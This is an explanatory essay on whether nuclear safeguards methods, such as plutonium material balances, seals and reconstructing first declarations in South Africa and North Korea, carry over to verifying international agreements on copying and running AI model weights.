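# Conservation of nuclear material and the copying of AI model weights: what treaty verification can rely on

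## Nuclear safeguards and trained AI models

In arms control and related fields, verification means checking that the parties to an agreement are keeping it. The best-established verification system is nuclear safeguards, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that countries with civilian nuclear industries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Safeguards work largely because uranium and plutonium are physical substances. If someone takes some from a plant, less remains there, and an inspector with good records and instruments can find the shortfall.

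Researchers have begun to ask whether agreements on artificial intelligence could rely on checks similar to nuclear safeguards. However, a trained AI model is a set of computer files, and copying it leaves the original intact. The question has recently become practical. On 28 July 2026, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. If rival governments are to rely on such tools, they need to know which parts of the nuclear experience apply to computer files.

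### What safeguards are for

The legal basis of most safeguards is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All other parties agree never to make or acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. In return they keep the right to nuclear energy, which makes the inspectors' job hard. A country may lawfully run reactors, enrich uranium and separate plutonium from spent fuel, and much of the same material and equipment could be used in a weapons programme.

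Inspectors look for the diversion of nuclear material. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines diversion under the standard type of agreement as the removal of nuclear material from peaceful activities for weapons "or for purposes unknown". Because of the last phrase, unexplained missing material counts as a finding, and inspectors do not have to find a bomb or establish what a government intends. They aim to detect the diversion of a significant quantity, roughly the amount at which the possibility of making one bomb cannot be ruled out, in time for other governments to act. The risk of early detection should also deter states from trying. The agency offers what the glossary calls credible assurance, not certainty, and leaves punishment to others, chiefly the UN Security Council.

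Nuclear safeguards require a large field operation. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, checked more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* why the effort centres on material. Obtaining weapon-usable uranium or plutonium is the hardest step in making a bomb, while design and assembly are relatively simple. Both metals are also fairly rare and emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track.

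Conservation of nuclear material only helps an agency whose inspectors can get in to measure it, though. In September 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, called the agency's lack of information about Iran's nuclear programme a "serious proliferation concern". The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi* reported that the agency had by then been unable to verify the programme for over a year. Grossi told the agency's General Conference that same month that it had had to withdraw its inspectors. Anadolu Agency's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu* reported that, apart from one inspection at the Bushehr power plant in June, they had done no verification on the ground in Iran for more than six months. Without inspectors there to measure Iran's uranium, a shortfall would go unnoticed.

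### Safeguards and arms control

In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Panda and McKeon, who both come from nuclear weapons policy, distinguish two kinds of verification that people often conflate when they apply nuclear history to AI. They describe safeguards as *intra*-state: an outside agency inspects one country's nuclear industry to determine whether it is civilian. A state fails to comply if it refuses safeguards or if inspectors catch it violating them. Arms control is *inter*-state, because states agree to limit their weapons or tests and each judges whether the others' observed behaviour fits the terms. Deploying a forbidden weapon would violate such an agreement, regardless of whether the state's plutonium was accounted for.

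Arms control has no standard verification method. The forum post *If you can't trust, then verify* recounts that for two decades American inspectors were stationed outside a Russian missile factory and x-rayed every container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the equivalent in Utah. For treaties that ban nuclear tests, Baker describes a very different method, a network of about 300 sensor stations that pick up the waves and airborne particles from an explosion so analysts can work out where it happened. A test ban restricts an act, so analysts can detect a violation without knowing how many warheads a country owns.

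An AI agreement between the United States and China would fit neither arms control nor safeguards neatly. Its parties would be rivals, as in arms control, but most of what they had to check would be in commercial data centres, which is closer to safeguards. Panda and McKeon observe that people writing about AI usually apply the safeguards model to computing inside a state. They add that the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification have been political, and they expect the same for AI. Better instruments would not remove those obstacles, but the choice of model still matters technically, because IAEA safeguards rely far more on the conservation of nuclear material than a test ban does.

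### Declarations, and who checks them

Under safeguards, plant operators measure and account for their nuclear material, the state declares these accounts to the IAEA, and the agency checks them independently. One of the standard reports is the physical inventory listing. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes it as a complete itemised list for a facility or accounting area, giving the material's type, quantity, location and form (pellets, powder, gas or solution), and what has changed since the last report. Analysts compare the state's reports with inspectors' measurements, and then with other information, including news reports, scientific papers and tips from other governments.

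A state's declaration is *correct* if every entry in it is true. Listing plutonium that is no longer in the store, for instance, would make it incorrect. A correct declaration is still not *complete* if the state has left something out, such as a second plant in another province. In March 1995 the IAEA's governing board insisted that safeguards should verify both correctness and completeness. The IAEA (2013) repeated the board's wording in a report on how it applies safeguards to whole states.

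For its first decades, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concentrated on the facilities that states had declared. Baker finds that this system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, and that Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections. The agency responded with reforms from 1993, and in 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement under which states disclose more and inspectors may visit more places.

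Conservation mainly helps inspectors check the correctness of a state's declaration. If the accounts show 100 kilograms in a store and the scales show 92, either the accounts are wrong or the material has gone somewhere. Weighing the material in that store cannot reveal a plant that the state never declared. To find such a plant, the agency needs satellite images, environmental samples, intelligence from governments and access to suspicious sites.

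Writers on AI use two terms from computer security for the parties to such a check. The *prover* must show that it complies, and the *verifier* checks. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the prover may be trying to prove something false. In the nuclear case the prover is the state, even where private companies own the reactors, and the verifier is the IAEA. The United States and the Soviet Union verified each other directly, so each held both roles. For AI the prover could be a company or a government, and the verifier a government body or some third party. "Prove" is used loosely here, since a verifier might decide that being 90 per cent sure is enough.

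### Weights, training and inference

The AI models that answer questions and write software are neural networks. They turn an input, such as a question, into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers they multiply by are called *weights*, and a large model has many billions of them. The program that carries out the arithmetic is short by comparison and fairly standard. The values of the weights distinguish a capable model from a useless one of the same design.

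*Training* is the process that finds those values. It usually begins with random numbers. The computer runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over an enormous body of text and other data. When training stops, the weights are fixed and the developer saves them as files. *Inference* is the use of the finished model. A computer loads the weights into memory and applies them to a new input. This does not change the weights, so the model does not wear out with use.

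Both processes need specialised chips because they consist of vast amounts of the same simple arithmetic. An AI chip performs many of these operations at once and keeps the weights in fast memory nearby. An ordinary processor could do the same arithmetic, but would take impractically long for a large model.

Developing a leading model takes thousands of high-end chips over several months, and Baker and colleagues put the frontier near hundreds of thousands of chips by early 2025. The computing needed for inference ranges from whole data centres for a company with hundreds of millions of users to very little for a person asking one copy a single question. An essay in Palladium estimates that research and training can take more than half of the computing costs at major laboratories, with inference making up the rest. A firm that starts from an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may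 download, pays only for inference.

### What a copy leaves behind

When someone removes 8 kilograms of plutonium from a store, which is the significant quantity for that metal, the store holds 8 kilograms less. Copying a model's weights to another drive creates a second complete model and leaves the original file unchanged. An inspector could compare the original digit by digit with a record made the previous day and find no difference.

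The amount of plutonium in a country is not constant, because reactors create it from uranium, fission uses it up, and some of it decays in storage. The IAEA's accounts have entries for such gains and losses. Inspectors rely on the fact that these changes follow known physics and operators can calculate them, so any other change needs an explanation. Measurements also have errors, which may hide a small theft, and the material balance (the comparison of recorded with measured amounts) has to take this into account.

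A state that diverts nuclear material has to hide the shortfall. The agency lists ways a state could do this, including falsifying records, borrowing material from another facility during an inspection, and replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies. Copying a model's weights leaves the original file in place, so there is no shortfall to hide.

Copying does leave evidence outside the original file. The data have to cross a cable or leave on a drive, a computer may log the transfer, and the new copy takes up storage somewhere. To find this evidence, someone has to be watching when the transfer happens or look in the right place afterwards. A plutonium shortfall, by contrast, is still there at the next inspection unless the state has replaced the missing material.

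Verifying that a declaration of model weights is correct therefore does not help show that it is complete. A check on declared plutonium also provides evidence about whether any of it has gone elsewhere, while a check on declared weights can confirm only that the right file is in the right place. To detect diversion of a model, the verifier has to establish whether an undeclared copy exists anywhere. The IAEA failed to answer this kind of question in Iraq, and a model is much smaller than what inspectors were looking for there. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive.

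Declaring model weights is more sensitive than declaring plutonium, because a developer that hands over its weights for checking has handed over the model itself, not just a list of what it holds. Baker and colleagues therefore assume that provers would submit such material only through technology that lets a verifier test it without being able to take it away.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* contrasts technical knowledge, which can be copied indefinitely, with nuclear technology, which depends on finite and geographically concentrated raw materials. This is right about weights and raw materials, but each field has both copyable and scarce parts. A bomb design is as easy to copy as any other document. Safeguards can still work because the design is of little use without fissile material. AI also depends on a scarce physical input, chips,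 and copying weakens a treaty less if the forbidden activity still requires many of them.

### Making, possessing and running a model

A treaty might restrict making a model, possessing it, or running it. For example, it could limit new training runs, ban possession of a dangerous model's weights, or require a model to pass certain tests before anyone offers it to the public.

Copying model weights does little to help anyone conceal the training of a new model. A developer with a thousand copies of last year's model still needs the chips, the electricity and the months to train a better one. But copying lets others obtain an existing model without doing anything that a rule on training would cover. They can also train the copy further for a special purpose, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. A limit on training can therefore hold back new models while doing nothing about the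 spread of existing ones.

Rules on possession are fully exposed to the problem of copying. Storing a model's weights takes no AI chips and almost no power. A verifier would have to establish that no copy exists outside the declared places, and inspecting the declared copy cannot show this. A thief who steals a tenth of the plutonium needed for a bomb must steal that amount nine more times, but one successful transfer of a model yields all of it, and every copy can be copied again.

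Running a model falls in between. Each copy in use occupies chips, and copying the file does not copy the chips. A state that wanted to serve a forbidden model to millions of people, or to run a very large number of copies at once, would need more hardware than it could easily hide. At that scale, the rule resembles a test ban, since the verifier looks for an activity and does not need to track the inventory. The resemblance is weaker for smaller operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a verifier monitoring inference must know about all of it, which means every copy of the model in use. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to computing on the scale of thousands of chips, and acknowledge that a frontier model may not need to run at that scale to be dangerous. A small operation also involves fewer people who might report it.

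Small-scale use of AI models requires less hardware than it used to. Stanford researchers cited in a Foreign Affairs essay found that models running on a user's own device could accurately answer 71 per cent of queries in 2025, up from 23 per cent in 2023. These models are smaller than those in the largest data centres, but a person can download one to a laptop and run it offline.

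## Plutonium accounting at reprocessing plants

Because nuclear material is conserved, inspectors can look for a shortfall, but they still have to tell a real one from a measurement error. This is hardest at reprocessing plants, which extract weapons-usable plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Operators chop up the fuel, dissolve it in nitric acid and separate out the plutonium chemically. For much of the process, the plutonium is in solution in pipes and tanks, where nobody can count it.

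### Counting whole items

Inspectors have a much easier job where nuclear material stays inside whole objects, as it does at most reactors and fuel stores. The IAEA calls these sites item facilities. The objects are mostly fuel assemblies, which are bundles of metal-clad rods. Inspectors count the assemblies, check their identities and test some with instruments in case any are dummies. For example, spent fuel under water gives off a faint blue glow that inspectors can detect from above the pool with a special viewer. The count should match the books exactly. If the books list 500 assemblies and the pool holds 499, there has been at least a clerical error.

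The IAEA's basic formula for the number of items inspectors must test is n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), where N is the number of items in the store, D is the number a state would have to replace with dummies to obtain the amount of concern, and β is the chance inspectors will accept of missing every dummy. About two spent assemblies from a common type of power reactor hold one significant quantity of plutonium, according to Lyman's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005), so D is 2. In a pool of 500 assemblies, inspectors must test 342 for a 90 per cent chance of testing at least one dummy, or 147 for a 50 per cent chance. The formula assumes that the instrument recognises every dummy tested.

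At *bulk handling facilities*, including reprocessing plants, the material is a liquid, powder or gas. Operators have to weigh, sample and analyse it, and each step introduces some error.

### The material balance

Accountants divide a plant into areas and draw up a balance for each one, normally once a year. The operator measures everything in the area and compares the result with the records, using this equation:

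MUF = opening inventory + additions − removals − closing inventory

MUF is the material unaccounted for. The opening inventory is what the operator measured at the end of the previous period. Additions are mostly fuel arriving for processing. Removals include finished plutonium leaving the area, waste that the operator has measured and discarded, and plutonium lost through radioactive decay. The opening inventory plus additions minus removals is the *book inventory*, the amount that should be there. The closing inventory is the amount the operator actually finds.

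Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000 and sends out 7,900. It should have 400 left. If the operator measures 360, the MUF is 40 kilograms. If the operator measures 420 instead, the MUF is minus 20, an apparent gain.

The IAEA expects the material unaccounted for (MUF) at a bulk plant to differ from zero even when no material has been diverted. Some plutonium sticks to the insides of pipes and equipment (*hold-up*) and some ends up in scrap and waste, and both are hard to measure. The measurements also have random errors, which vary from one measurement to the next and tend to cancel out. Systematic errors, such as those from a badly calibrated tank, push every result the same way, so repeating the measurement does not reduce them.

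Statisticians combine all these errors into a standard deviation, which measures the uncertainty of the balance and which the IAEA writes as σMUF. They then check whether the MUF is larger than measurement error would plausibly produce. The agency's reference value for the uncertainty is 1 per cent at a plutonium reprocessing plant, 0.5 per cent at a plant making plutonium fuel and 25 per cent at a waste store. These values date from the 1970s, and the agency still gives them in its 2022 glossary.

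### How much plutonium a 1 per cent error can hide

The Rokkasho plant in Japan is designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. About 1 per cent of spent fuel is plutonium, so the plant would handle some 8,000 kilograms of it a year. A 1 per cent uncertainty in that amount is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. These figures come from a 2009 report by Shirley Johnson, who formerly led the IAEA's safeguards project at Rokkasho, as quoted in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014).

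Inspectors cannot raise an alarm at every positive MUF, because about half of all balances would have one even if no plutonium had been diverted. The IAEA's outside advisers recommended a false-alarm rate below 5 per cent and at least a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a 5 per cent false-alarm rate puts the alarm threshold at 1.645 standard deviations, which for Rokkasho is about 132 kilograms.

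A state that removed exactly 132 kilograms would have an even chance of escaping the alarm, because measurement error would pull the MUF below the threshold half the time. For a 95 per cent chance of an alarm, the true loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations higher, or about 3.3 standard deviations in total. That is roughly 264 kilograms, 33 times the 8 kilograms that inspectors want to be able to detect.

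Marvin Miller of MIT made this calculation in 1990 and got 246 kilograms. Lyman revisited Miller's paper fifteen years later and gave the formula as 3.29 times the relative uncertainty times the amount of plutonium processed between inventories. Miller's result corresponds to about 7,500 kilograms of plutonium a year instead of 8,000. At 8,000 kilograms, the stricter 1 per cent false-alarm rate that the IAEA mentions as an example raises the detectable loss to about 318 kilograms.

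If 8 kilograms were diverted, the annual balance would have about a 6 per cent chance of raising an alarm, barely more than the 5 per cent chance when nothing is missing. To detect a loss that small with 95 per cent probability, the operator would have to reduce the uncertainty to about 0.03 per cent. Johnson acknowledged in 2006 that even an uncertainty of 0.7 or 0.8 per cent, which is better than the reference value, would leave Rokkasho far from the goal.

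Lowering the alarm threshold would catch more diversions but also produce more false alarms. Kuperman and colleagues warn that false alarms interrupt production, and that operators who hear too many may start to ignore them or switch the system off. For a time the IAEA avoided this problem by adopting a relaxed goal that matched what its instruments could detect. Lyman found no mention of this goal in the agency's 1991 inspection criteria or its 2001 glossary. Some people described its removal as a return to stricter standards, but Lyman suspected that the removal hid how poor the accounting was.

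### Closing the balance more often

The uncertainty grows with the amount of plutonium in each balance, so one remedy is to close the balance more often. If Rokkasho closed its balance weekly, each balance would cover about 154 kilograms. A 1 per cent error would be 1.5 kilograms, and inspectors could reliably detect a loss of about 5 kilograms. Miller likewise found that weekly inventories would reveal the sudden removal of one significant quantity.

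However, a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, because staff have to clean out the equipment, measure everything and resolve the discrepancies. *Near-real-time accounting* avoids shutting down the plant. The operator keeps detailed running records, sends them to the IAEA almost immediately, and measures or estimates the plutonium still inside the equipment. These measurements are less exact. Kuperman and colleagues cite a 6 per cent uncertainty for one of the monitoring systems at Rokkasho. On 100 kilograms of plutonium in process, that would be 6 kilograms, which would raise the smallest detectable loss from about 5 kilograms to about 20. That is still far less than the 264 kilograms for the annual balance, but more than two significant quantities.

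A state could also take a little plutonium at a time. Removing 8 kilograms over a year means taking about 154 grams a week, far too little to detect in any single week's measurements. Inspectors can add the weekly results together, but how much this helps depends on the type of error. If the 1 per cent error in the weekly flows were purely random, the uncertainty over the year would fall to about 11 kilograms, but it would still be 80 kilograms if the error were the same bias every week.

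Diversion is harder to detect at larger plants. An early analysis held by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that inspectors could meet their goals for detecting sudden diversions at plants handling up to about 1,500 kilograms of plutonium a year. To meet the goals for gradual diversions, a plant of that size would need additional safeguards features in its design. Plants handling 8,000 to 10,000 kilograms a year would need some further capability.

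### The missing plutonium at Tokai

In January 2003 the Japanese government announced that its older reprocessing plant, at Tokai, had extracted 206 kilograms less plutonium than it should have since opening in 1977. The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003) reported that the government had told the IAEA about the shortfall and had denied that anyone had removed plutonium from the plant. The shortfall was about 25 significant quantities, or nearly 3 per cent of all the plutonium that had supposedly passed through the plant.

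The comparison was between an estimate and a measurement, because plutonium forms inside reactor fuel during use and nobody weighs it before the fuel reaches the reprocessing plant. Accountants call the gap between the amount the sender states and the amount the recipient measures a *shipper/receiver difference*. If the estimate was too high, that error explains some of Tokai's missing plutonium.

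In April the government cut the figure to 59 kilograms. According to Lyman, it now attributed 106 kilograms to liquid waste and 12 to the fuel's metal cladding, and calculated that another 29 had decayed into americium, a different element. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reported that the science ministry blamed a computational error and the difficulty of estimating how much plutonium the fuel had contained. The IAEA had acknowledged in January that past measurements of the waste were inadequate. Its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, was still confident that nobody had diverted any material, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*.

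The revised figure is plausible. The plant had extracted 6.9 tonnes of plutonium, so a constant error of 1 per cent would amount to 69 kilograms, more than the 59 that remained unexplained. But the same figures would fit a diversion of 8 kilograms at some point in those 25 years. Lyman doubted that anyone could know the amounts in the waste and cladding as precisely as the government's breakdown implied.

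A cheating state would also want to adjust the waste figure. The IAEA warns that a state can use unverified discards to bring the MUF to any value it likes. There is no evidence that Japan did this, and inspectors could check, because plutonium discarded as liquid waste is still in the waste tanks. The IAEA had agreed with Japan in 1996 to sample the tanks at random.

Hold-up caused a separate dispute at a fuel factory on the same site. By 1994 the factory's MUF had reached about 69 kilograms, and the operator believed that the plutonium was stuck inside the gloveboxes, the sealed enclosures in which staff handle it. An instrument built to measure the plutonium in place had an uncertainty of about 15 per cent, or roughly 10 kilograms, which is more than a significant quantity. The IAEA therefore wanted the operator to cut the gloveboxes open.

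The operator refused until a campaign group in Washington made the discrepancy public. The operator then shut the plant, spent $100 million removing and replacing old gloveboxes, and announced in November 1996 that the MUF was below 10 kilograms. Kuperman and colleagues note that this was still at least one significant quantity. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of such material within a month, but this case took more than two years to settle after it became public.

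### The leak at THORP

A pipe at the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield, in north-west England, began leaking before 28 August 2004, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed*. Staff did not find the leak until April 2005, by which time 83,000 litres of dissolved fuel had run onto the floor of a closed concrete cell. The liquid contained about 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kilograms of plutonium, or 20 significant quantities. An early estimate had put the plutonium at 190 kilograms.

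Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* explains that the broken pipe fed a tank in which operators weighed the dissolved fuel. Plutonium was therefore escaping just before the plant measured what it had received. In March 2005 the operator's safeguards department noticed an abnormal shipper/receiver difference. Several of the safety detectors that might have revealed the leak were not working. In April staff sent a camera into the cell because they could not account for all the fuel, according to Process Engineering's *'Complacency' exacerbated Thorp leak* (2005).

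The accountants detected the loss, but only after months of leakage. The operator's inquiry found that the plant was shut down more than a month after the first clear signs of trouble. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the inquiry also concluded that staff might have recognised the problem many months earlier if they had questioned abnormal results and followed the sampling procedures.

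In 2001 the operator and Euratom, the European body that applied safeguards at the plant, jointly described THORP's near-real-time accounting as "fully operational", but after the leak the operator said its accounting system was never meant to track material in anything close to real time. Euratom's inspectors had the same goal as the IAEA, to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month, and they had access to the operator's accounts. Lyman found no indication that they noticed the leak sooner than the operator did.

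The explanation for the shortfall was much easier to check than the one at Tokai. Once staff knew where the liquid was, they could measure it and pump it back into the plant (World Nuclear News, *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence*). Repairs and cleaning kept THORP closed for almost three years (Forwood 2009, *Britain's reprocessing boondoggle*).

### Seals and cameras

Inspectors also use seals and cameras, partly because they cannot be everywhere and the accounts are imprecise. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since an inspector closed it. The simplest seals are loops of wire with unique markings. Electronic seals monitor a loop, such as a fibre-optic cable, and log each time it opens and closes. Cameras record movements while inspectors are away. If the seals are intact and the recordings show nothing unusual, inspectors can rely on their earlier measurements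 instead of repeating them all.

At reprocessing plants, operators and inspectors have sealed tanks of plutonium solution and installed cameras over the spent fuel pools and the route to the cell where machines chop up the fuel. Kuperman and colleagues point out that a plant has too many pipes, valves, pumps and tanks to seal or monitor them all. They consider seals and cameras a useful addition to accounting but not a replacement for it. Johnson recommended extra checks at Rokkasho, many of which inspectors could carry out on random visits at short notice.

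A broken seal or a failed camera does not prove that anything is missing, since someone may have broken the seal by accident or in an emergency. The IAEA settles such cases by measuring the material again. If all the fuel assemblies are still in the store and test as genuine, the broken seal matters much less. Checking a drive of model weights again would not show whether someone had copied them, since copying leaves the file intact.

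### An anomaly that someone must explain

Kuperman and colleagues conclude from this record that governments should not allow new or larger plants, especially in countries that raise proliferation concerns, until safeguards can meet the goals set for them. They are right that an annual balance at a plant the size of Rokkasho cannot reliably reveal the loss of one bomb's worth of plutonium. At THORP, twenty times that amount went unnoticed for months.

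But conservation still makes cheating harder than these figures suggest, because a state has to hide the missing material in its accounts somehow. It can keep accurate records and hope that the MUF looks like measurement error. The IAEA calls this *diversion into MUF*, and it becomes riskier as the amount grows. The state can instead falsify the records to show plutonium that is no longer there, but then an inspector who measures the right container will find too little in it. Or it can claim that the plutonium went into the waste, which inspectors can sample.

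A discrepancy also remains in the accounts until someone explains it. CNIC, a Japanese campaign group, notes in *Data*, its summary of Japan's plutonium stocks, that a plant's MUF may be positive one year and negative the next, but the total over several years can exceed a significant quantity even if no single year does. Inspectors track this running total. If errors are random, it should rise more slowly than the amount of plutonium processed. A total that keeps rising in step with production suggests hold-up, a biased instrument or diversion. Inspectors can test for the first two by opening the equipment and recalibrating the instruments.

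Plutonium missing from the accounts is sometimes found in the plant years later. When a French plutonium fuel plant at Cadarache closed in 2004, its operator estimated that about 8 kilograms remained in the gloveboxes. By October 2009, two weeks into a clean-up, workers had collected 22 kilograms, and the French atomic energy commission thought the total might reach 39. The accounts had understated the plutonium in the plant by enough to make several bombs.

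None of this forces a government to answer promptly or honestly. In 2011 IAEA inspectors found a discrepancy of 19.8 kilograms of nuclear material, mainly natural uranium and process waste, at a laboratory in Iran. Iran's clarifications helped reduce it, but part was still unexplained in early 2013. Lyman complains that the agency is reluctant to treat unresolved discrepancies as violations, and so leaves them open for years. The team that designed Rokkasho's safeguards thought full cooperation between the agency, the state and the operator was the most important factor in their success.

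Even with full cooperation, the equation only covers changes since the opening inventory. Each opening inventory comes from the previous balance, and the first comes from the state's initial declaration. If the state left 50 kilograms of plutonium out of that declaration, every later balance could still add up without it.

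## First declarations by South Africa and North Korea

An initial declaration is hard to check when a country has run enrichment or reprocessing plants for years before inspectors arrive. The IAEA faced this problem in South Africa in late 1991 and in North Korea in 1992. In both countries, inspectors worked out what the plants should have produced and compared that with what the government had listed.

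### South Africa's enriched uranium

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991, and its safeguards agreement took effect on 16 September. On 30 October it submitted its initial declaration, which included highly enriched uranium. Uranium atoms come in several weights, called isotopes, and only uranium-235 can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent of it, highly enriched uranium at least 20 per cent, and weapons-grade uranium about 93 per cent. South Africa had made its highly enriched uranium in a pilot plant that started up in the 1970s and had never been under safeguards.

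Inspectors could weigh and analyse the uranium that South Africa showed them, but they had to reconstruct fifteen years of production to find out whether there had ever been more. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the government first offered the plant's operating records, and the inspectors then asked for and obtained its accounts, records of its electricity consumption since 1980 and details of imported uranium. Agreements of this type require states to keep records for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s.

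An enrichment plant splits incoming uranium (the *feed*) into an enriched product and a depleted remainder (the *tails*), without creating or destroying uranium-235. The uranium-235 in the product and tails should therefore add up to the amount in the feed. If it falls short, the plant may have made more product than the state declared. The inspectors calculated this balance. They also checked whether the declared output fitted the plant's records of electricity use and running time, which South Africa would also have had to falsify to hide any production.

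The operating records agreed with one another and with the declared output, but the uranium-235 balance did not close, probably because of errors in measuring the tails, the depleted uranium left after enrichment. The plant's managers had measured the valuable product carefully but had no formal programme for checking their measurements of the tails, which were worth little.

Small errors in the estimated uranium-235 content of the tails matter because the quantity of tails is so large. Fetter (1993), in *Nuclear Archaeology*, calculated that making 5.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium leaves about 1,000 kilograms of tails, if the tails are 0.2 per cent uranium-235. Those tails hold 2 kilograms of uranium-235, and the product holds about 5.1. If the tails were 0.3 per cent uranium-235, they would hold 3 kilograms, leaving 4.1 for the product. An error of a tenth of a percentage point therefore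 changes the estimated output by a fifth.

According to Göttsche's *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security* (2024), South Africa calculated that the poorly measured tails made its output uncertain by plus or minus 526 kilograms of uranium-235, at 95 per cent confidence. That is 21 times the IAEA's significant quantity for highly enriched uranium, which is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (2015) put the country's whole stock at 700 to 750 kilograms at the end of 2014. South Africa said the actual gap in its accounts was less than a fifth of 526 kilograms, which could still have been about 100 kilograms, or four significant quantities.

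In September 1992 the inspectors reported that they had "found no evidence" that the declared inventory was incomplete, which is weaker than saying that it was complete. They made four more visits and went through thousands of records, which substantially reduced the discrepancy. A year later, in *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the IAEA found it "reasonable to conclude" that the amount the plant could have produced was consistent with the amount declared. Göttsche points out that the agency still could not strictly exclude extra production. Inspectors stated that all the highly enriched uranium was accounted for only after they had fully measured the wastes, which took several years.

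### The weapons South Africa had dismantled

On 24 March 1993 South Africa's president announced that the country had built nuclear weapons and given them up. It had completed six devices and started a seventh. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, the treaty had not obliged South Africa to reveal this when it joined. The head of its Atomic Energy Corporation said the government had feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq.

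Inspectors suspected a South African weapons programme soon after they first arrived. In 1992, acting on information, they visited an air force target range at Vastrap in the Kalahari desert. They found a corrugated metal building on a concrete floor, took samples and reported no evidence of nuclear testing. No nuclear test had taken place there, but South Africa had completed two test shafts at the site by 1977.

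South Africa's uranium declaration appears to have been sound from the start, even though the visit to Vastrap did not reveal the weapons programme. Staff had melted down the uranium from the weapons and returned it to the Atomic Energy Corporation by 6 September 1991, ten days before the safeguards agreement took effect, so the declared stock included it. After the announcement, inspectors compared the corporation's records with those of Armscor, the state arms company that had built most of the devices. The IAEA concluded from these records that all the highly enriched uranium supplied for weapons had been returned.

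South Africa had destroyed most of the classified weapons documents by the day before the announcement. Inspectors could still trace the highly enriched uranium because both organisations had recorded its transfer, but they could not trace the natural and depleted uranium used in experimental devices because neither organisation had thought it worth recording.

### Dating North Korea's plutonium

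North Korea joined the treaty in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement did not take effect until April 1992. By then a reactor at Yongbyon had been running for about six years without inspectors. It was fueled with natural uranium and used graphite to slow the neutrons, a design well suited to making weapons-grade plutonium. In its initial declaration of 4 May 1992, North Korea said it had separated plutonium at the site's reprocessing plant only once, in 1990, from a few damaged fuel rods. Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, gives the declared amount as about 100 grams and Göttsche gives it as 84 grams, both far too little for a bomb.

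Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the liquid waste, and wiped the insides of the gloveboxes where staff had handled the purified metal. Laboratories could work out from the wipes when the separation had taken place. Plutonium from a reactor contains several isotopes, and one of them, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so newly purified plutonium contains almost none. Americium then builds up again at a known rate. If R is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241, the time since separation is approximately:

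t = ln(1 + R) / λ

Here λ is the decay rate of plutonium-241, about 0.0485 a year. The ratio is about 0.05 after one year, 0.10 after two and 0.16 after three. If North Korea had separated plutonium only in 1990, wipes taken in mid-1992 should all have given a ratio of about 0.10. Albright reports that the results instead indicated three campaigns, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

The method will make plutonium look older than it is if reprocessing leaves some americium behind, and it will give an in-between date if a wipe picks up plutonium from two campaigns. Neither error would make plutonium from 1990 look as if it had been purified in 1991.

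Tests on material of known age support the technique. *Verification of the content, isotopic composition and age of plutonium* reports that the calculated ages of eight old plutonium neutron sources agreed with their recorded production dates. In *Improved Plutonium and Americium Photon Branching Ratios from Microcalorimeter Gamma Spectroscopy* (2020), better nuclear data reduced the uncertainty in the age of a roughly 50-year-old sample from 146 to 99 days.

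Another isotope, plutonium-240, showed that the plutonium and the waste had not come from the same fuel. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium-239 absorbs a neutron and becomes plutonium-240. Reprocessing separates elements chemically, and all plutonium isotopes behave almost identically in this process, so the product and the traces of plutonium left in the waste should have the same proportions of each isotope. Göttsche gives the plutonium-240 content as 2.4 per cent in the product but about 2.25 per cent in the waste, so North Korea must have reprocessed other fuel as well.

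North Korean officials replied that waste from a small laboratory separation in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste. They also said the IAEA had misjudged how irradiation varied across the reactor. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought this could explain a few of the discrepancies, but not those in the gloveboxes.

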